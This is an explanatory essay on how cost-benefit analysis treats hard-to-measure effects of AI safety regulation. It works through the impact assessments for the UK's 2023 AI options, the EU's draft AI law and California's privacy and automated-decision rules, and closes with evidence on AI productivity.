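# Hard-to-measure benefits and harms in the cost-benefit analysis of AI safety rules

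## How an impact assessment counts the effects of an AI rule

Cost-benefit analysis is a way to judge a policy by comparing its total benefits to society with its total costs, in money wherever possible. Governments use it for proposed rules on car design, pollution, banking and much else, and they have begun to use it for rules on artificial intelligence (AI). They set out the expected costs and benefits of a proposed rule in an official document called an impact assessment, or a regulatory impact analysis in American agencies.

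An AI safety rule may require developers to test a powerful model for dangerous abilities before release, to report serious incidents, or to let a person review decisions made by software. Some effects of such rules are easy to price, such as the hours staff spend on paperwork. Many of the larger effects are hard to price because there is no agreed figure for the inventions a rule may delay, a rare catastrophe it may prevent, or slow damage to public knowledge. Analysts usually describe these effects in words and leave them out of the total. Whether this skews the analysis of AI rules, in which direction, and whether it changes what governments decide depends first on how analysts build the total.

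### Building the total

An impact assessment counts only the differences a rule makes from a baseline, which is the analyst's forecast of what would happen without the rule. Suppose a testing rule covers ten companies, and the tests cost each company $2 million a year. If seven of them already run the tests voluntarily, the rule costs $6 million a year instead of $20 million. Its benefits also come only from the three companies that change their behaviour. The baseline is unusually hard to forecast for AI, because the abilities of models and the safety practices of companies can change a great deal within a year, while an assessment may look ten years ahead.

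The analyst then compares the rule with alternatives, such as a version that covers fewer companies, or a duty to publish test results without a duty to test. Clark (2025), writing as acting head of the White House office that reviews federal rules, instructs American agencies in *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* to include doing nothing among the alternatives they assess, and to pick the one with the largest net benefits unless a statute requires something else.

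The time horizon is the number of years over which effects count. Analysts discount later years, giving a dollar next year slightly less weight than a dollar today. At a yearly discount rate r, an effect worth X in t years has a present value of X / (1 + r)^t. The net present value of a rule is the present value of its monetised benefits minus that of its monetised costs over the whole period. The choice of rate can determine whether a rule has a net benefit. For example, a rule might cost $100 million now and prevent $150 million of harm ten years from now. At 3%, the prevented harm has a present value of about $112 million, so the rule has a net benefit of about $12 million. At 7%, the present value falls to about $76 million, and the rule has a net cost of about $24 million.

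Deaths need a price before they can enter this sum. Regulators do not put a value on any particular person. They start from what people will pay for small cuts in their own risk of dying, and scale that up to one expected death avoided, a figure called the value of a statistical life. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein ran the White House review office from 2009 to 2012. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, uses the example of people who will pay $90, and no more, to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000. The calculation takes one line:

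$90 ÷ (1/100,000) = $9 million

If 100,000 people would each pay $90 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. A rule that prevents two expected deaths a year therefore adds $18 million a year to the benefits. This standard figure is less certain than it looks, because some of the evidence comes from the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs, and Sunstein doubts that workers know the risks of their workplaces well.

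### Why benefits of AI appear as costs

An impact assessment measures the effects of a rule, so it counts the benefits and harms of AI only where the rule changes them. The cost of a rule is everything society gives up because of it, including benefits of AI that people lose or wait longer for. The benefit is everything society gains from the rule, mainly the AI harms it prevents. For example, if a rule delays software that would have caught cancers earlier, the later diagnoses count as a cost, while the savings from preventing an AI-enabled fraud count as a benefit.

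People who expect AI to be more useful will estimate higher costs from a restrictive rule, and people who expect it to be more dangerous will estimate higher benefits. Someone who expects AI to be both very useful and very dangerous should expect the rule to have very large costs and very large benefits.

This reversal applies to the usual kind of rule, which restricts some use of AI. But a rule can also increase the use of AI. If hospitals buy more diagnostic software because they trust the tests that a rule requires, the extra diagnoses are a benefit of the rule. If a rule pushes users towards a careless foreign provider, the added harm is a cost. When an agency repeals a rule, it counts the paperwork saved as a benefit and the protection lost as a cost.

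### Four groups of effects, and the error from leaving two out

An effect is monetised if analysts give it a value in money and include it in the total. It is unquantified if they describe it in words, or rate it low, medium or high, and leave it out of the total. Costs and benefits can each be monetised or unquantified, which makes four groups.

| | In money, inside the total | In words or ratings, outside the total |
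|---|---|---|
| **Cost of the rule** | Staff time and computing that developers spend on required tests (Cm) | A medical tool that reaches patients two years late, or never (Cu) |
| **Benefit of the rule** | Money that people no longer lose to an AI-assisted fraud (Bm) | A lower chance that someone uses AI to make a biological weapon (Bu) |

The late medical tool is a forgone benefit, a gain from AI that a rule prevents or delays. The weapon is a tail risk, a very large loss with a low or unknown probability. Another common entry in the bottom right-hand cell is epistemic erosion, gradual damage to people's ability to form accurate beliefs and to trust shared sources of information.

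With B for benefits, C for costs, m for monetised and u for unquantified, the arithmetic is short:

Reported net benefit = Bm − Cm

True net benefit = (Bm + Bu) − (Cm + Cu)

Error = true − reported = Bu − Cu

The error in the published total equals the net benefit it omits. The total makes the rule look worse than it is if the omitted net benefit is positive, and better than it is if the omitted net benefit is negative. The formula assumes that the monetised figures are right, and any mistakes in them are a separate source of error.

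Suppose a testing rule has monetised benefits of $30 million and monetised costs of $80 million, for a reported net loss of $50 million. If its unquantified benefits are actually worth $200 million and its unquantified costs $60 million, the reported figure is too low by $140 million, and the rule has a true net benefit of $90 million. Now suppose a licensing rule for AI in hospitals has monetised benefits of $120 million and monetised costs of $80 million, for a reported net gain of $40 million. If its unquantified benefits are worth $30 million and its unquantified costs, mostly from delayed treatments, are $150 million, the reported figure is too high by $120 million, and the rule has a true net loss of $80 million. A minister who relied on the published totals would reject the testing rule and adopt the licensing rule, which would be the wrong decision in both cases.

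Missing estimates do not by themselves show which way an assessment is biased. Counting the unquantified effects doesn't show this either, since ten small benefits can be worth less than one large cost. Anyone who claims that impact assessments are biased for or against AI safety rules needs a separate reason to think that either the unquantified benefits or the unquantified costs are usually larger.

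Analysts also leave out some effects that they have estimated. By convention, they treat a payment from one party to another as a transfer, in which the gain and the loss cancel. Greg Leiserson of the Tax Law Center at New York University argues against this convention in *Reforming regulation*, an October 2026 proposal. He describes a set of measures against tax avoidance by large partnerships, which the US Treasury announced in 2024 and expected to raise more than $100 billion over a decade. When the Trump administration later moved to reverse one part of them, the only economic effect in its analysis was a $163 million saving in compliance costs. Fines under an AI rule and damages that developers pay to victims would cancel out in the same way, but the extra care developers take to avoid them would still count as an effect.

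### Three reasons why an effect has no number

Sunstein separates three objections to putting a number on an effect. The first is that regulators may lack the necessary knowledge. They may not know how many people a rule will help, or they may know that but not what the help is worth to each person. For instance, he asks whether regulators know what people would pay to protect their privacy online.

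The second objection is that money is the wrong measure of how a rule affects people's lives. Sunstein imagines that people in wheelchairs would each pay $200 a year for independent access to public toilets. The total for all users may be less than the cost of building the access, even though they might gain far more in quality of life than everyone else would lose. Willingness to pay also depends on how much money people have. The same problem arises with an AI rule that lets poor applicants challenge an automated refusal of welfare payments, because they could pay very little for it.

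The third objection is that some goods cannot be compared. On this view, dignity is a different kind of thing from money, and no amount of money is equivalent to it. Someone might say this of the right to be sentenced by a human rather than a program in a criminal court.

The remedy depends on the objection to monetising an effect. If the problem is missing knowledge, research can in principle supply it and allow the effect to be monetised. Better data on what people would pay does not answer someone who thinks willingness to pay is the wrong measure, or that no measure exists. Sunstein grants that human goods are plural, but he thinks officials cannot avoid giving dignity some value when they decide, and he suggests that willingness to pay may serve as a lower bound. He is mainly concerned with missing knowledge, which he treats as a matter of degree because even confident point estimates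 rest on probabilities. Missing knowledge also explains much of what goes uncounted in AI assessments. A death from an AI-assisted attack has the same standard monetary value as a death on the road, but analysts don't know how likely the attack is or how far a given rule would reduce that likelihood. Where nobody can defend any probability with reasonable confidence, the situation is one of deep uncertainty, and more research may not help soon.

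One rule can raise several of these objections at once. In 2014 the US Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new vehicles, estimating the cost at $546 million to $620 million and the quantified benefits at $265 million to $396 million. Sunstein calculates that the monetised benefits fell short of the costs by at least $200 million on most reasonable assumptions. The department issued the rule anyway, pointing to effects outside the total. It lacked the knowledge to quantify the benefit of easier parking. The lifelong anguish of a parent who has backed over their own child raised doubts about whether the standard value of a life measured the right thing. The particular risk to disabled and old people raised a question of fairness that adding up payments does not answer. The department judged that the net value of the unquantified effects, Bu − Cu, was more than large enough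 to cover the gap.

### Who requires the analysis, and what American agencies must do with the rest

In the United States, the main requirement comes from Executive Order 12866 (1993). As the Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* (2024) explains, agencies must send significant rules to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs and analyze the largest ones more fully. In 2023, President Biden raised the threshold for that fuller analysis from $100 million to $200 million of yearly economic effect. President Trump revoked Biden's order, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review* records, and Clark's guidance of April 2025 uses $100 million again. The same guidance extends the requirement to agencies that had long been exempt, including the Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Communications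 Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, all of which could write rules that affect AI. The order applies only to agencies, so Congress can pass an AI law without any such analysis, though agencies that write rules under the law will need one. Agencies don't have to follow the result of the analysis, since statutes and the president's priorities also shape what they do.

Other governments have similar duties. British departments prepare impact assessments under the Better Regulation Framework, the European Commission assesses its own proposals when it expects them to have significant effects, and California requires a standardised assessment for regulations with an economic impact above $50 million in a year.

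Circular A-4, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (the president's budget office), sets out how American agencies should do cost-benefit analysis. The office issued it in 2003 and replaced it in November 2023 with a version that lowered the discount rates and gave more guidance on effects that are hard to monetise. On 12 February 2025 the office withdrew the new version and restored the 2003 text. Two months later its director restored the 1992 text of the companion circular on discount rates (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). The White House list of budget-office memoranda, which runs to 24 June 2026, contains nothing later on A-4, and in October 2026 Leiserson still described the requirement for cost-benefit analysis as current.

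The restored text has agencies discount future effects at 3% and 7%, where the 2023 version used 2%, so it gives less weight to both the distant harms an AI rule prevents and the distant benefits it holds back. It also centres the analysis on American citizens and residents and puts effects abroad in a separate report. The 2023 draft gave agencies more scope to count those effects, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023). Because American developers sell their models worldwide, the main total leaves out harms that a rule prevents abroad and benefits that it holds back there.

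Under the 2003 circular, agencies should quantify the effects they can, describe the rest, and present both together in the summary of each alternative. The circular includes a caution that the option with the largest monetised net benefit is not necessarily the best one when important effects have no price. Agencies must then use professional judgement about how much those effects matter. Where they are likely to matter, agencies must also carry out a break-even analysis, which calculates how large the unquantified effect would have to be for the benefits to equal the costs. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the budget office in 2023 dropped a statement that relying on "a materially incomplete monetized BCA" (benefit-cost analysis) could mislead, and kept a milder warning that such an analysis could be an inadequate summary. Neither the 2003 text nor its short-lived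 successor contains a formula for weighing described effects against the monetised total, so officials decide for themselves how much those effects count.

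## What governments have counted when assessing AI rules

The UK, the European Union and California have all assessed their own proposed AI rules. British and Californian officials left most of the harm that their rules would prevent out of their totals. Yet the UK estimated an overall loss, while California estimated a gain of more than $200 billion, largely because California could use crime statistics and the UK relied on guesses about public trust.

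### Three options for the UK

In March 2023 the British government opened a consultation on how to regulate AI. Its analysis, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023), compares three options with doing nothing. Under option 1, existing regulators, such as those for medicines and data protection, would voluntarily apply shared principles like fairness and transparency. Option 2, which the government preferred, would also legally require those regulators to take the principles into account, and would set up a central team of about 50 people to monitor risks and coordinate. Neither option would put new legal obligations on companies. Option 3 would create a single AI regulator to enforce binding rules that mirror the EU's draft law, with bans on some uses of AI and fines of up to 6% of a company's global revenue.

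The money figures cover ten years, in 2019 prices, at a discount rate of 3.5%.

| | Option 1: voluntary principles | Option 2: duty on regulators (preferred) | Option 3: new regulator, binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monetised costs | £203.4m | £387.0m | £7,566.7m |
| Monetised benefits | £35.9m | £35.9m | £56.7m |
| Net present value | −£167.6m | −£351.1m | −£7,510.1m |
| Reduced AI risks and harms | Low | Medium | High |
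| Harmless uses of AI blocked by mistake | Low | Low | High |

All three options have negative monetised totals, so they score worse than doing nothing, which has a total of zero. The preferred option, option 2, is about £183 million worse in total than the milder option 1. The two have the same monetised benefit because the department assumed that they would raise public trust equally. Everything the government hoped to gain by choosing option 2 over option 1 is therefore left out of the total and appears in ratings, such as a medium instead of a low reduction in harm.

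The department warns, under its table of costs, that readers can compare a rating across the options but not across different kinds of cost. Readers also can't use the ratings to weigh a cost against a benefit. Option 3 is rated "high" both for reducing harm and for blocking harmless uses of AI, and the table doesn't show which effect is larger. Readers therefore can't tell whether the omitted effects amount to a net benefit or a net cost.

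The consumer harms row also covers many different harms. Earlier in the document, officials describe biased hiring software, election deepfakes, recommendation algorithms that promote polarising content, and pricing software that learns to keep prices high. They also discuss a future AI that is as capable as people across many fields and might pursue its goals in ways that threaten human survival, and they call it prudent to build up the ability to regulate such risks. None of these harms has its own line among the benefits, so if a rule made a catastrophe less likely, the table could reflect that only in its rating for consumer harms.

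### How public trust became £35.9 million

The only monetised benefit is extra profit for companies that sell AI. The department reasoned that regulation makes people trust AI more, and that people who trust it more buy more of it. It took the method from *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), a study it had commissioned from the consultancy Frontier Economics. For options 1 and 2, the calculation for a single year is as follows.

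1. Experts estimated how far the rules would raise trust on a scale from 1 to 5. They put the rise at 0.05 of a point.
2. Officials converted trust into perceived risk. Earlier research lists five sources of perceived risk, and they thought that AI rules would affect two, social risk and security risk. They therefore counted two-fifths of the rise in trust, so that perceived risk falls by 0.02 of a point.
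3. A study of online shopping links perceived risk to people's intention to buy, with a coefficient of 0.12. Multiplying 0.02 by 0.12 gives a change in intention of 0.0024.
4. Officials treated this as a 0.24% rise in the revenue of the British AI sector. Their forecast for 2023 was £11,232 million, so the rise is worth about £27 million.
5. They assumed that a tenth of revenue is profit.

0.05 × 40% × 0.12 × £11,232 million × 10% = £2.7 million

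Under option 3, the experts expected trust to rise by 0.08 of a point, which gives a little over £4 million. A second, similar calculation assumes that trusting customers share more data and that the data make AI companies more productive, which adds about £0.1 million a year. Over ten years, allowing for growth in the AI sector and discounting, these benefits total £35.9 million for options 1 and 2.

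Several steps in this calculation are weak. Counting two of five sources of risk as 40% assumes that all five matter equally. Step 4 treats a change in what shoppers say they intend to do as an equal percentage change in what they spend. The department calls the coefficient a weak assumption because it comes from e-commerce, not AI. It also assumed that trust in AI starts at 4 out of 5, although it cites a survey in which only 32% of British respondents trusted companies' use of AI, the lowest share among 27 countries.

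The chain measures the wrong thing, and better inputs would not fix that. It would count the full benefit for a rule that reassured the public without making anything safer, but none for a rule that stopped AI systems from injuring people if the public didn't notice. The calculation also leaves out what buyers gain from the extra AI they buy.

Officials tested how much the result depends on their inputs. With lower values for trust and the shopping coefficient, the benefit of options 1 and 2 falls to £4.2 million, and with higher values it rises to £121.6 million, a 29-fold range. Every option still shows a loss. Option 1 loses about £22 million even when the highest benefit is combined with the lowest estimate of how many companies would act on the rules. The loss seems robust to changes in these inputs, but the test varies only the effects already in the total, so it doesn't show how the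 result would change if officials added the harm the rules prevent.

### The estimates that officials kept out of the total

The department came close to pricing one of those harms. It cites a 2018 study by the Centre for Economics and Business Research, which put the cost of workplace discrimination to the British economy at £127 billion. Officials then supposed that AI causes 1% of this discrimination and that regulation makes a discriminatory outcome 10% less likely:

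£127 billion × 1% × 10% = £127 million

Officials rounded this to roughly £100 million and left it out of the total. The document gives no evidence for the 1% or the 10%. Officials could no longer find the 2018 study online, so they didn't know what period the £127 billion covers. This harm alone would exceed the preferred option's average cost of £44.8 million a year if the figure is yearly, but it might not if the figure covers a longer period. The illustration also uses the same 10% for every option, so it would not have helped anyone choose between them.

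Officials had a monetary value for a single case of discrimination. British tribunals award £900 to £8,600 for the hurt caused by a minor, isolated act, and £25,700 to £42,900 for serious ones. But officials didn't know how many cases AI causes or what share of them regulation would prevent. This is Sunstein's problem of missing knowledge, and a study of British employers could in principle reduce it.

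Officials also left a much larger figure out of the benefits. The department forecast that British spending on AI in 2025 would be £119 billion in a central case and £139 billion in an optimistic one, with unclear regulation as one of six barriers between the two. Officials assumed that better rules would close 10% to 20% of the gap, adding £2 billion to £4 billion of spending a year. Spending is not a net benefit, because buyers pay for it and part of it is wages. But if only a tenth of it were profit, the margin officials assumed elsewhere, that profit would be £200 million to £400 million a year, enough to turn the preferred option's loss into a gain.

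Officials also left out a possible cost of similar size. If British rules differ from those of trading partners, exporters may lose sales. Using an index of trade barriers, officials put the upper limit on this loss at £480 million of AI exports a year, more than the preferred option's ten-year cost. They did not claim that the loss would be close to that limit, and lost sales overstate lost welfare, much as extra spending overstates a gain. Still, either this cost or the omitted benefit could be much larger than the published total, and including them would change that total in opposite directions.

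### Cost figures that rest on guesses

The cost estimates look more solid. For the preferred option, officials counted £201.9 million for companies to comply, £128.6 million for the regulators' extra work, £48.4 million in lost profits, £5.2 million for companies to read the new guidance and £2.9 million to set up the central team. Some of these estimates are very detailed. For example, officials allowed three minutes to read each of 60 pages, at £36.45 an hour, which comes to £109 for a small company.

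The compliance figure, more than half the total, has much less behind it. Officials began with estimates made for the EU's draft law, which put the cost of compliance at £36,981 for each high-risk AI system and £3,305 for a simpler system that interacts with people. Option 2 creates no legal obligations for companies, so there was no text from which to work out their costs. Officials had to guess how companies would react to regulators' renewed interest in AI. They made four assumptions:

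- companies that act spend 10% of what the EU's rules would cost them
- 80% of the companies that sell AI act
- 10% of the companies that use AI act
- the users spend half as much per system as the sellers

The department grades its assumptions green, amber or red according to the strength of the evidence. It graded all four red and wrote "No evidence to support this estimate" beside each one. The calculation multiplies the assumptions together, so an error in any of them changes the result by the same proportion. If companies spent 20% of the EU's cost instead of 10%, compliance would cost £403.8 million, more than the total reported cost of the option.

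A monetary figure in an impact assessment is not always based on measurement. Officials guessed at a 10% share of compliance costs and included the result in the total, but left out their guess of a 10% cut in discrimination. The evidence for the two guesses was about equally thin, and including only one of them was a decision about presentation. The guesses they included added more to costs (£201.9 million) than to benefits (£35.9 million).

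The estimated loss for option 3 also depends on guesses, but it is so large that no plausible correction to the existing inputs would turn it into a gain. When officials varied the number of companies affected, the loss ranged from £4.4 billion to £10.5 billion, and they took this spread as a further reason to reject the option. An equally wide spread in the harm prevented might have counted in its favour, but they had no figures for that.

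### Lost benefits of AI in the British figures

Officials did put a monetary value on one forgone benefit. They assumed that option 3 would ban the products of 3.25% of British AI companies, or about 110 companies, with average revenue of £3.4 million each. At a 10% profit margin, these companies would lose about £37 million of profit in the first year. Officials also assumed a loss a tenth as large under options 1 and 2, because regulators might enforce existing law more strictly.

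This total covers only the sellers. Suppose a lender uses AI to approve people with short credit histories, and a ban on scoring people's social behaviour accidentally applies to its software. The total includes the seller's lost profit, but not the lender's losses or the harm to borrowers who can no longer get a loan. The department mentions a case much like this one, and rates the blocking of harmless AI as a low cost for options 1 and 2 and a high cost for option 3.

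Officials also did not estimate how much customers would lose from higher prices, because AI products and their prices vary so much. Companies will pass some of their compliance costs on to customers, and estimates of that share in other industries range from 20% to 100%. Some customers will stop buying and the rest will pay more. Both groups lose consumer surplus, the gap between the most a buyer would pay for something and its price.

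The department's officials concluded that the net effect of regulation on innovation was unclear and left it out of the total. Regulation can draw staff and money away from research, and it can prohibit a product that would have been useful. It can also steer research towards safer products, as product safety law has done. Based on what happened when EU data protection law came into force, officials calculated that new rules might temporarily cut the investment rate of small companies by 0.9%, but they left that out too. They had evidence that companies that adopt AI tend to produce more per worker, but no estimate of how much the rules would slow adoption.

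Frontier Economics gives three reasons why its model may understate the effects of regulation. AI companies tend to be unusually productive, other industries use AI in their own production, and the model leaves out any loss of research. The consultancy could not put a value on preventing harm, which it calls a key benefit of regulating AI. It warns that it is "tempting to only look at the quantitative analysis" and asks readers to weigh the numbers and the descriptions together, but it offers no method for doing so.

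### The EU's costs, and how the UK reused them

The European Commission published an assessment and a supporting study for its draft AI law in 2021. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reports initial estimates that compliance would cost €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion in 2025. The benefits the EU expected were less harm from AI and a chance for its rules to become the world's de facto standard. British officials doubted that the rules would become the standard, because they thought they were too expensive for others to copy.

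The EU range covers one year, so it is not directly comparable with the UK's £7.6 billion for option 3, which covers ten. The nearest British equivalent is the £561.6 million that companies would spend on compliance in 2023 under option 3. At the exchange rate in the British document, the EU range is about £1.4 billion to £2.9 billion, so the British figure is a fifth to two-fifths of the estimate for the whole EU. That seems high for one country, though the years differ and the two estimates may not cover the same companies. Companies that build AI for their own use and do not sell it would bear £512.8 million of the British figure.

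The two sets of figures are similar because the UK took its cost per AI system from the EU study. British officials therefore did not test the EU's estimates independently, and any error in the cost per system affects both. The cost covers documentation, checks on training data, human oversight, accuracy tests, and a formal check that the system meets the rules.

Both also depend heavily on how many AI systems count as high-risk. The British model assumes 8.1%. In a 2022 survey by the Initiative for Applied Artificial Intelligence, 33% of the businesses that replied thought they might fall into that category. When British officials used 33%, the estimated cost of compliance under option 3 rose from £6.7 billion to £21.0 billion. The survey figure may well be too high, since companies worried about a law have reason to fear the worst and were guessing how lawyers would interpret a draft.

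A compliance cost is what companies spend to obey a rule, so it leaves out products that companies delay or abandon because of the rule, and what customers lose as a result. In the same survey, 51% of start-ups said they were concerned that the EU law would slow AI innovation, and another 15% were considering giving up AI development or moving out of the EU. These answers suggest that the indirect costs are real but don't show how large they are, because some companies that say they may leave will stay, and some that leave will sell the same products from elsewhere.

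### California's $282 billion

In 2024 California's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, proposed a set of rules. The part most relevant to AI covers automated decision-making technology, which is software that makes or shapes important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. Companies would have to tell people before using it, let them opt out, and explain on request how they used it. The rules would also require companies to assess the privacy risks of handling personal data, and require many of them to carry out a yearly cybersecurity audit. To justify the rules, the agency argues that people cannot see how companies use their data and often misjudge the risks. If that is right, the amount people would pay for privacy is a poor guide to its value.

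In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, written for the agency, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimated the rules' costs and benefits. They expected the rules to affect 52,326 companies, which would together spend $3.5 billion in the first year.

| Part of the package | First-year cost | Monetised benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decision-making | $835m | None |
| Risk assessments | $207m | Less cybercrime, jointly with the audits: $1.5bn in 2027, $66.3bn in 2036 |
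| Cybersecurity audits | $2.0bn | As above |
| Updates to existing privacy rules | $369m | None |

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) gives no monetary benefit for the agency's rules on automated decisions, because the agency could not find the information to quantify benefits for consumers, such as less discrimination and more control over personal data. Taken alone, the rules would show a loss of $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each later year. They seem worthwhile in the total only because the same package includes cybersecurity audits.

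The $835 million is also a rough figure. Behnke and colleagues assumed that a software developer would spend four to six hours a day on the rules for 60 working days at $91.14 an hour, which comes to $21,874 to $32,810 per company. They did not know how many companies use automated decisions, so they calculated the total cost if a quarter, half or all of the companies covered by the privacy law did, and took the average.

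The benefits come from four steps, each with its own problem.

**Growth in crime.** The economists started with the losses that Californians had reported to the FBI from seven types of cybercrime, such as ransomware and identity theft, and projected that they would rise from $2.4 billion in 2027 to $105.2 billion in 2036. They calculated yearly growth by dividing the total percentage rise since 2016 by the number of years. They appear to have compounded this rate, since the projected benefits grow by roughly half every year, and doing so overstates growth. For example, if losses rose eightfold in seven years, the formula would give 100% a year, although the true compound rate is about 35%. Compounding 100% a year would produce a 128-fold rise over the next seven years instead of another eightfold one.

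To account for unreported crime, they then multiplied the losses by five, assuming that victims report only 20% of losses. The 20% comes from victims of one ransomware group, Hive, and they applied it to all seven crimes.

The economists assumed that the rules would cut cybercrime losses by 12.6%. This figure comes from an IBM survey, in which data breaches cost organisations that broke many security rules 12.6% more than the average. The economists applied it to every covered company, including those already following good security practice. The figure also measures the cost of each breach, and may be a poor guide to how often crimes happen. The economists call 12.6% conservative because California has more cybercrime than other states. That is a reason to expect higher losses, but not to expect an audit to prevent a larger share of them.

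The estimated benefit depends on how many companies the rules cover. Audits alone would apply to 25,167 companies, for a benefit of $734 million in 2027 and over $32 billion in 2036. Adding privacy risk assessments raises the number of companies to 52,326 and doubles the benefit. Half the benefit therefore comes from a provision that costs $207 million, and this estimate assumes that a risk assessment prevents as much crime as a full audit. The cost of risk assessments is an average over three scenarios, from 13,082 companies to 52,326, while the benefit is based only on the highest.

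For 2036 the whole calculation is:

$105.2 billion ÷ 20% × 12.6% = $66.3 billion

It implies that these seven crimes would cost Californians $526 billion that year. That is about an eighth of the state's current annual output, and it is very unlikely. In 2023, Californians reported to the FBI nearly $2.2 billion in losses from all internet crime. The inflated figure carried into the rest of the analysis. When the economists entered it into a model of the state's economy, the model projected that the rules would first eliminate 98,000 jobs and later make the economy grow.

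Business groups criticised the cost estimate. In comments published by the California Chamber of Commerce, CMC (2024) objects that the estimate covers only wages and payments to contractors, and leaves out the effects of consumers and companies changing their behaviour in response to the rules. The objection is sound, although the Chamber represents companies that would bear the costs. If many applicants opt out of automated screening and a bank goes back to slower and less accurate manual checks, the $835 million estimate does not include the loss. The economic model also omits it, because it starts from the same compliance costs.

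### California's revised figures

The agency's board approved a final version on 24 July 2025. Goodwin's *California’s New Privacy and Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025) notes that the board had removed the words "artificial intelligence" from earlier drafts. The rules still apply to AI that makes major decisions about people in areas such as housing, jobs and health care, but they no longer cover its use for behavioural advertising, according to Mondaq.

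The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, which officials signed in August and September 2025, puts the ten-year cost of the narrowed rules at $4.8 billion, down from roughly $10 billion in 2024. The estimated ten-year benefit rose from about $190 billion to $282 billion, although narrower rules should prevent less harm. Less cybercrime is still the only benefit with a money value. One reason for the rise is that the ten years now run from 2028 to 2037 instead of 2027 to 2036. Projected losses grow so fast that this one-year shift adds a very large final year, with a benefit of $111 billion in 2037 alone, almost two-fifths of the total.

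The statement also compares the rules with two alternatives, and the results make little sense. The first alternative, which apparently covers fewer companies, costs $7.8 billion, more than the rules. The second, which is apparently stricter, has a benefit of $186 billion, less than the rules. The agency probably updated the figures for the rules but kept the 2024 figures for the alternatives. The $186 billion nearly matches the 2024 benefit estimate for the original package, and in 2024 the agency lacked the information to estimate any extra benefit from stricter rules. If so, nobody can use the statement to choose between the options.

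On the same form, the agency describes its unquantified benefits as "much more significant" than the costs, without giving a reason. In the terms of the error formula, this is a claim that Bu is larger than Cu, and the assessment lacks the evidence needed to support it. According to a printed note on the form, state law encourages agencies to put a dollar value on benefits but does not require it, so an agency could comply by pricing only the costs. This agency also priced one benefit, and probably put it far too high.

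### What each government counted

The table sorts the effects by how officials treated them. The EU column covers only the estimates that the British department reports.

| | UK, 2023 | EU, 2021 | California, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Costs in the total** | Compliance, reading time, regulators' staff, sellers' lost profit on banned AI | Compliance: €1.6bn to €3.3bn in 2025 | Compliance, mostly staff time: $4.8bn over ten years |
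| **Benefits in the total** | Extra profit for AI sellers through public trust: £35.9m to £56.7m over ten years | None reported | Less cybercrime: $282bn over ten years |
| **Described or rated** | Less harm from AI, clearer rules, better-informed customers; harmless AI blocked, higher prices | Less harm from AI, a chance to set the global standard | Less discrimination, more control over personal data, less distress after data breaches |
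| **Estimated, but outside the total** | Workplace discrimination (about £100m), extra AI spending (£2bn to £4bn a year), lost exports (up to £480m a year) | None reported | None |
| **No estimate** | Lost consumer surplus, innovation, productivity, catastrophic risk | Products that companies delay or abandon | Useful AI that companies drop or consumers opt out of |

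## Why the benefits of AI that a rule may hold back are hard to count

None of the three governments estimated how much its rules might reduce output, innovation or value to users. To do so, an analyst has to trace several effects in sequence. A rule makes an AI product more expensive or delays it, which changes what developers build and how many people use it. Those changes affect how much the economy produces, and in turn how well off people are. An error at any step carries through to the final estimate, as it did when British officials estimated profit from public trust.

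Analysts know most about the first link, but mainly about its monetary cost. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, estimates that a good set of pre-release tests costs about $235,000, or 0.12% of the estimated $191 million that Google spent training its Gemini model. Wilson worked for an advocacy group that wanted Congress to require such tests, but even if the true cost were several times higher, it would still be small next to the cost of training. The delay that tests cause is harder to measure, because developers can run them while they finish a model and may have planned to run them anyway.

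Evidence is weaker on the later steps between a rule and the benefits it may hold back. Most evidence on how developers respond to rules comes from other industries. Experiments show that AI speeds up many tasks, but national statistics don't clearly show the gain. Many people use AI for free, so measured output misses much of what it is worth to them. Economists have worked on these problems by scaling up experimental results, by asking people how much money they would accept to give up AI, and by studying how earlier regulation affected innovation.

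### Scaling up from single tasks

The economist Imas reviews the research up to March 2026 in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* In one study, 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company resolved 14% to 15% more issues an hour with an AI assistant, and the least experienced resolved 30% to 35% more. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, AI support cut the number of breast scans that radiologists had to read by 44%, and the screening found 338 cancers, compared with 262 without it. But 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their own projects when they could use AI, and believed afterwards that it had sped them up by 20%.

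The best-known attempt to scale up such results is a 2024 paper by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He estimated the gain in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. His formula multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will take on by the average cost saving on those tasks:

4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66% over ten years

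The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* calls this estimate deliberately conservative. The savings came from experiments with early chatbots, before companies had coding agents that could work through long tasks. The formula covers cheaper ways of doing existing work but leaves out most of the gain from new products and faster research. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same two inputs with newer evidence and gets 1.5% by 2035, more than twice as much. The International Center for Law & Economics attributes the sharpest disagreements between forecasts to three assumptions: how many tasks AI can do, how fast companies adopt it, and how much they invest in the changes that make it useful.

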